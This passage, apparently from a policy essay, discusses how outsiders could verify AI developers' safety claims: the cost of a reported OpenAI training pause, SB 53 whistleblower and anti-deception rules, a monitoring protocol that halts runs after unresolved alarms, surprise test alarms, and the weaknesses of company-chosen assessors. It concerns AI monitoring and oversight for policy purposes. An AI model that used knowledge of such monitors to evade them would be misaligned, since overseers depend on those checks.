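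Even then, the assessor would need to know which models counted as "most capable", and OpenAI decided that itself. The cost of the pause is also uncertain. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for eleven days would waste 26.4 million chip-hours, or about $53 million at $2 an hour. If OpenAI used nine-tenths of the chips for other work, the waste would fall to about $5 million, plus whatever it lost through the delay. OpenAI may also have needed part of the pause to repair its containment anyway.

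There are still reasons to believe OpenAI. Many employees would have known if the training had continued, and SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have paused training could be illegal.

A promise to pause quickly would be easier to check. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an earlier two-week pause and new monitoring rules, which OpenAI had announced in August. Under these rules, an automatic monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to stop the run. An assessor could set off test alarms without warning and time the response.

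### Judgement and the five questions

An assessor's judgement has no unit, so parties can't bargain over small amounts of it. Each judgement is easy to assign to a company, but judgements can't be added up across companies. An "adequate" rating from a strict assessor may also mean more than a "good" rating from a lenient one.

Outsiders can't make such judgements without the company's help, which is the biggest difference between embedded assessment and measuring gases in the air. The company may also give only partial help, for example by letting assessors study a single training run that it has chosen.

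An AI company would find it difficult to deceive a good assessor for months, because hundreds of employees would have to keep their stories and records consistent. It could much more easily choose a weak assessor, and nothing in the White House deadlines prevents that.
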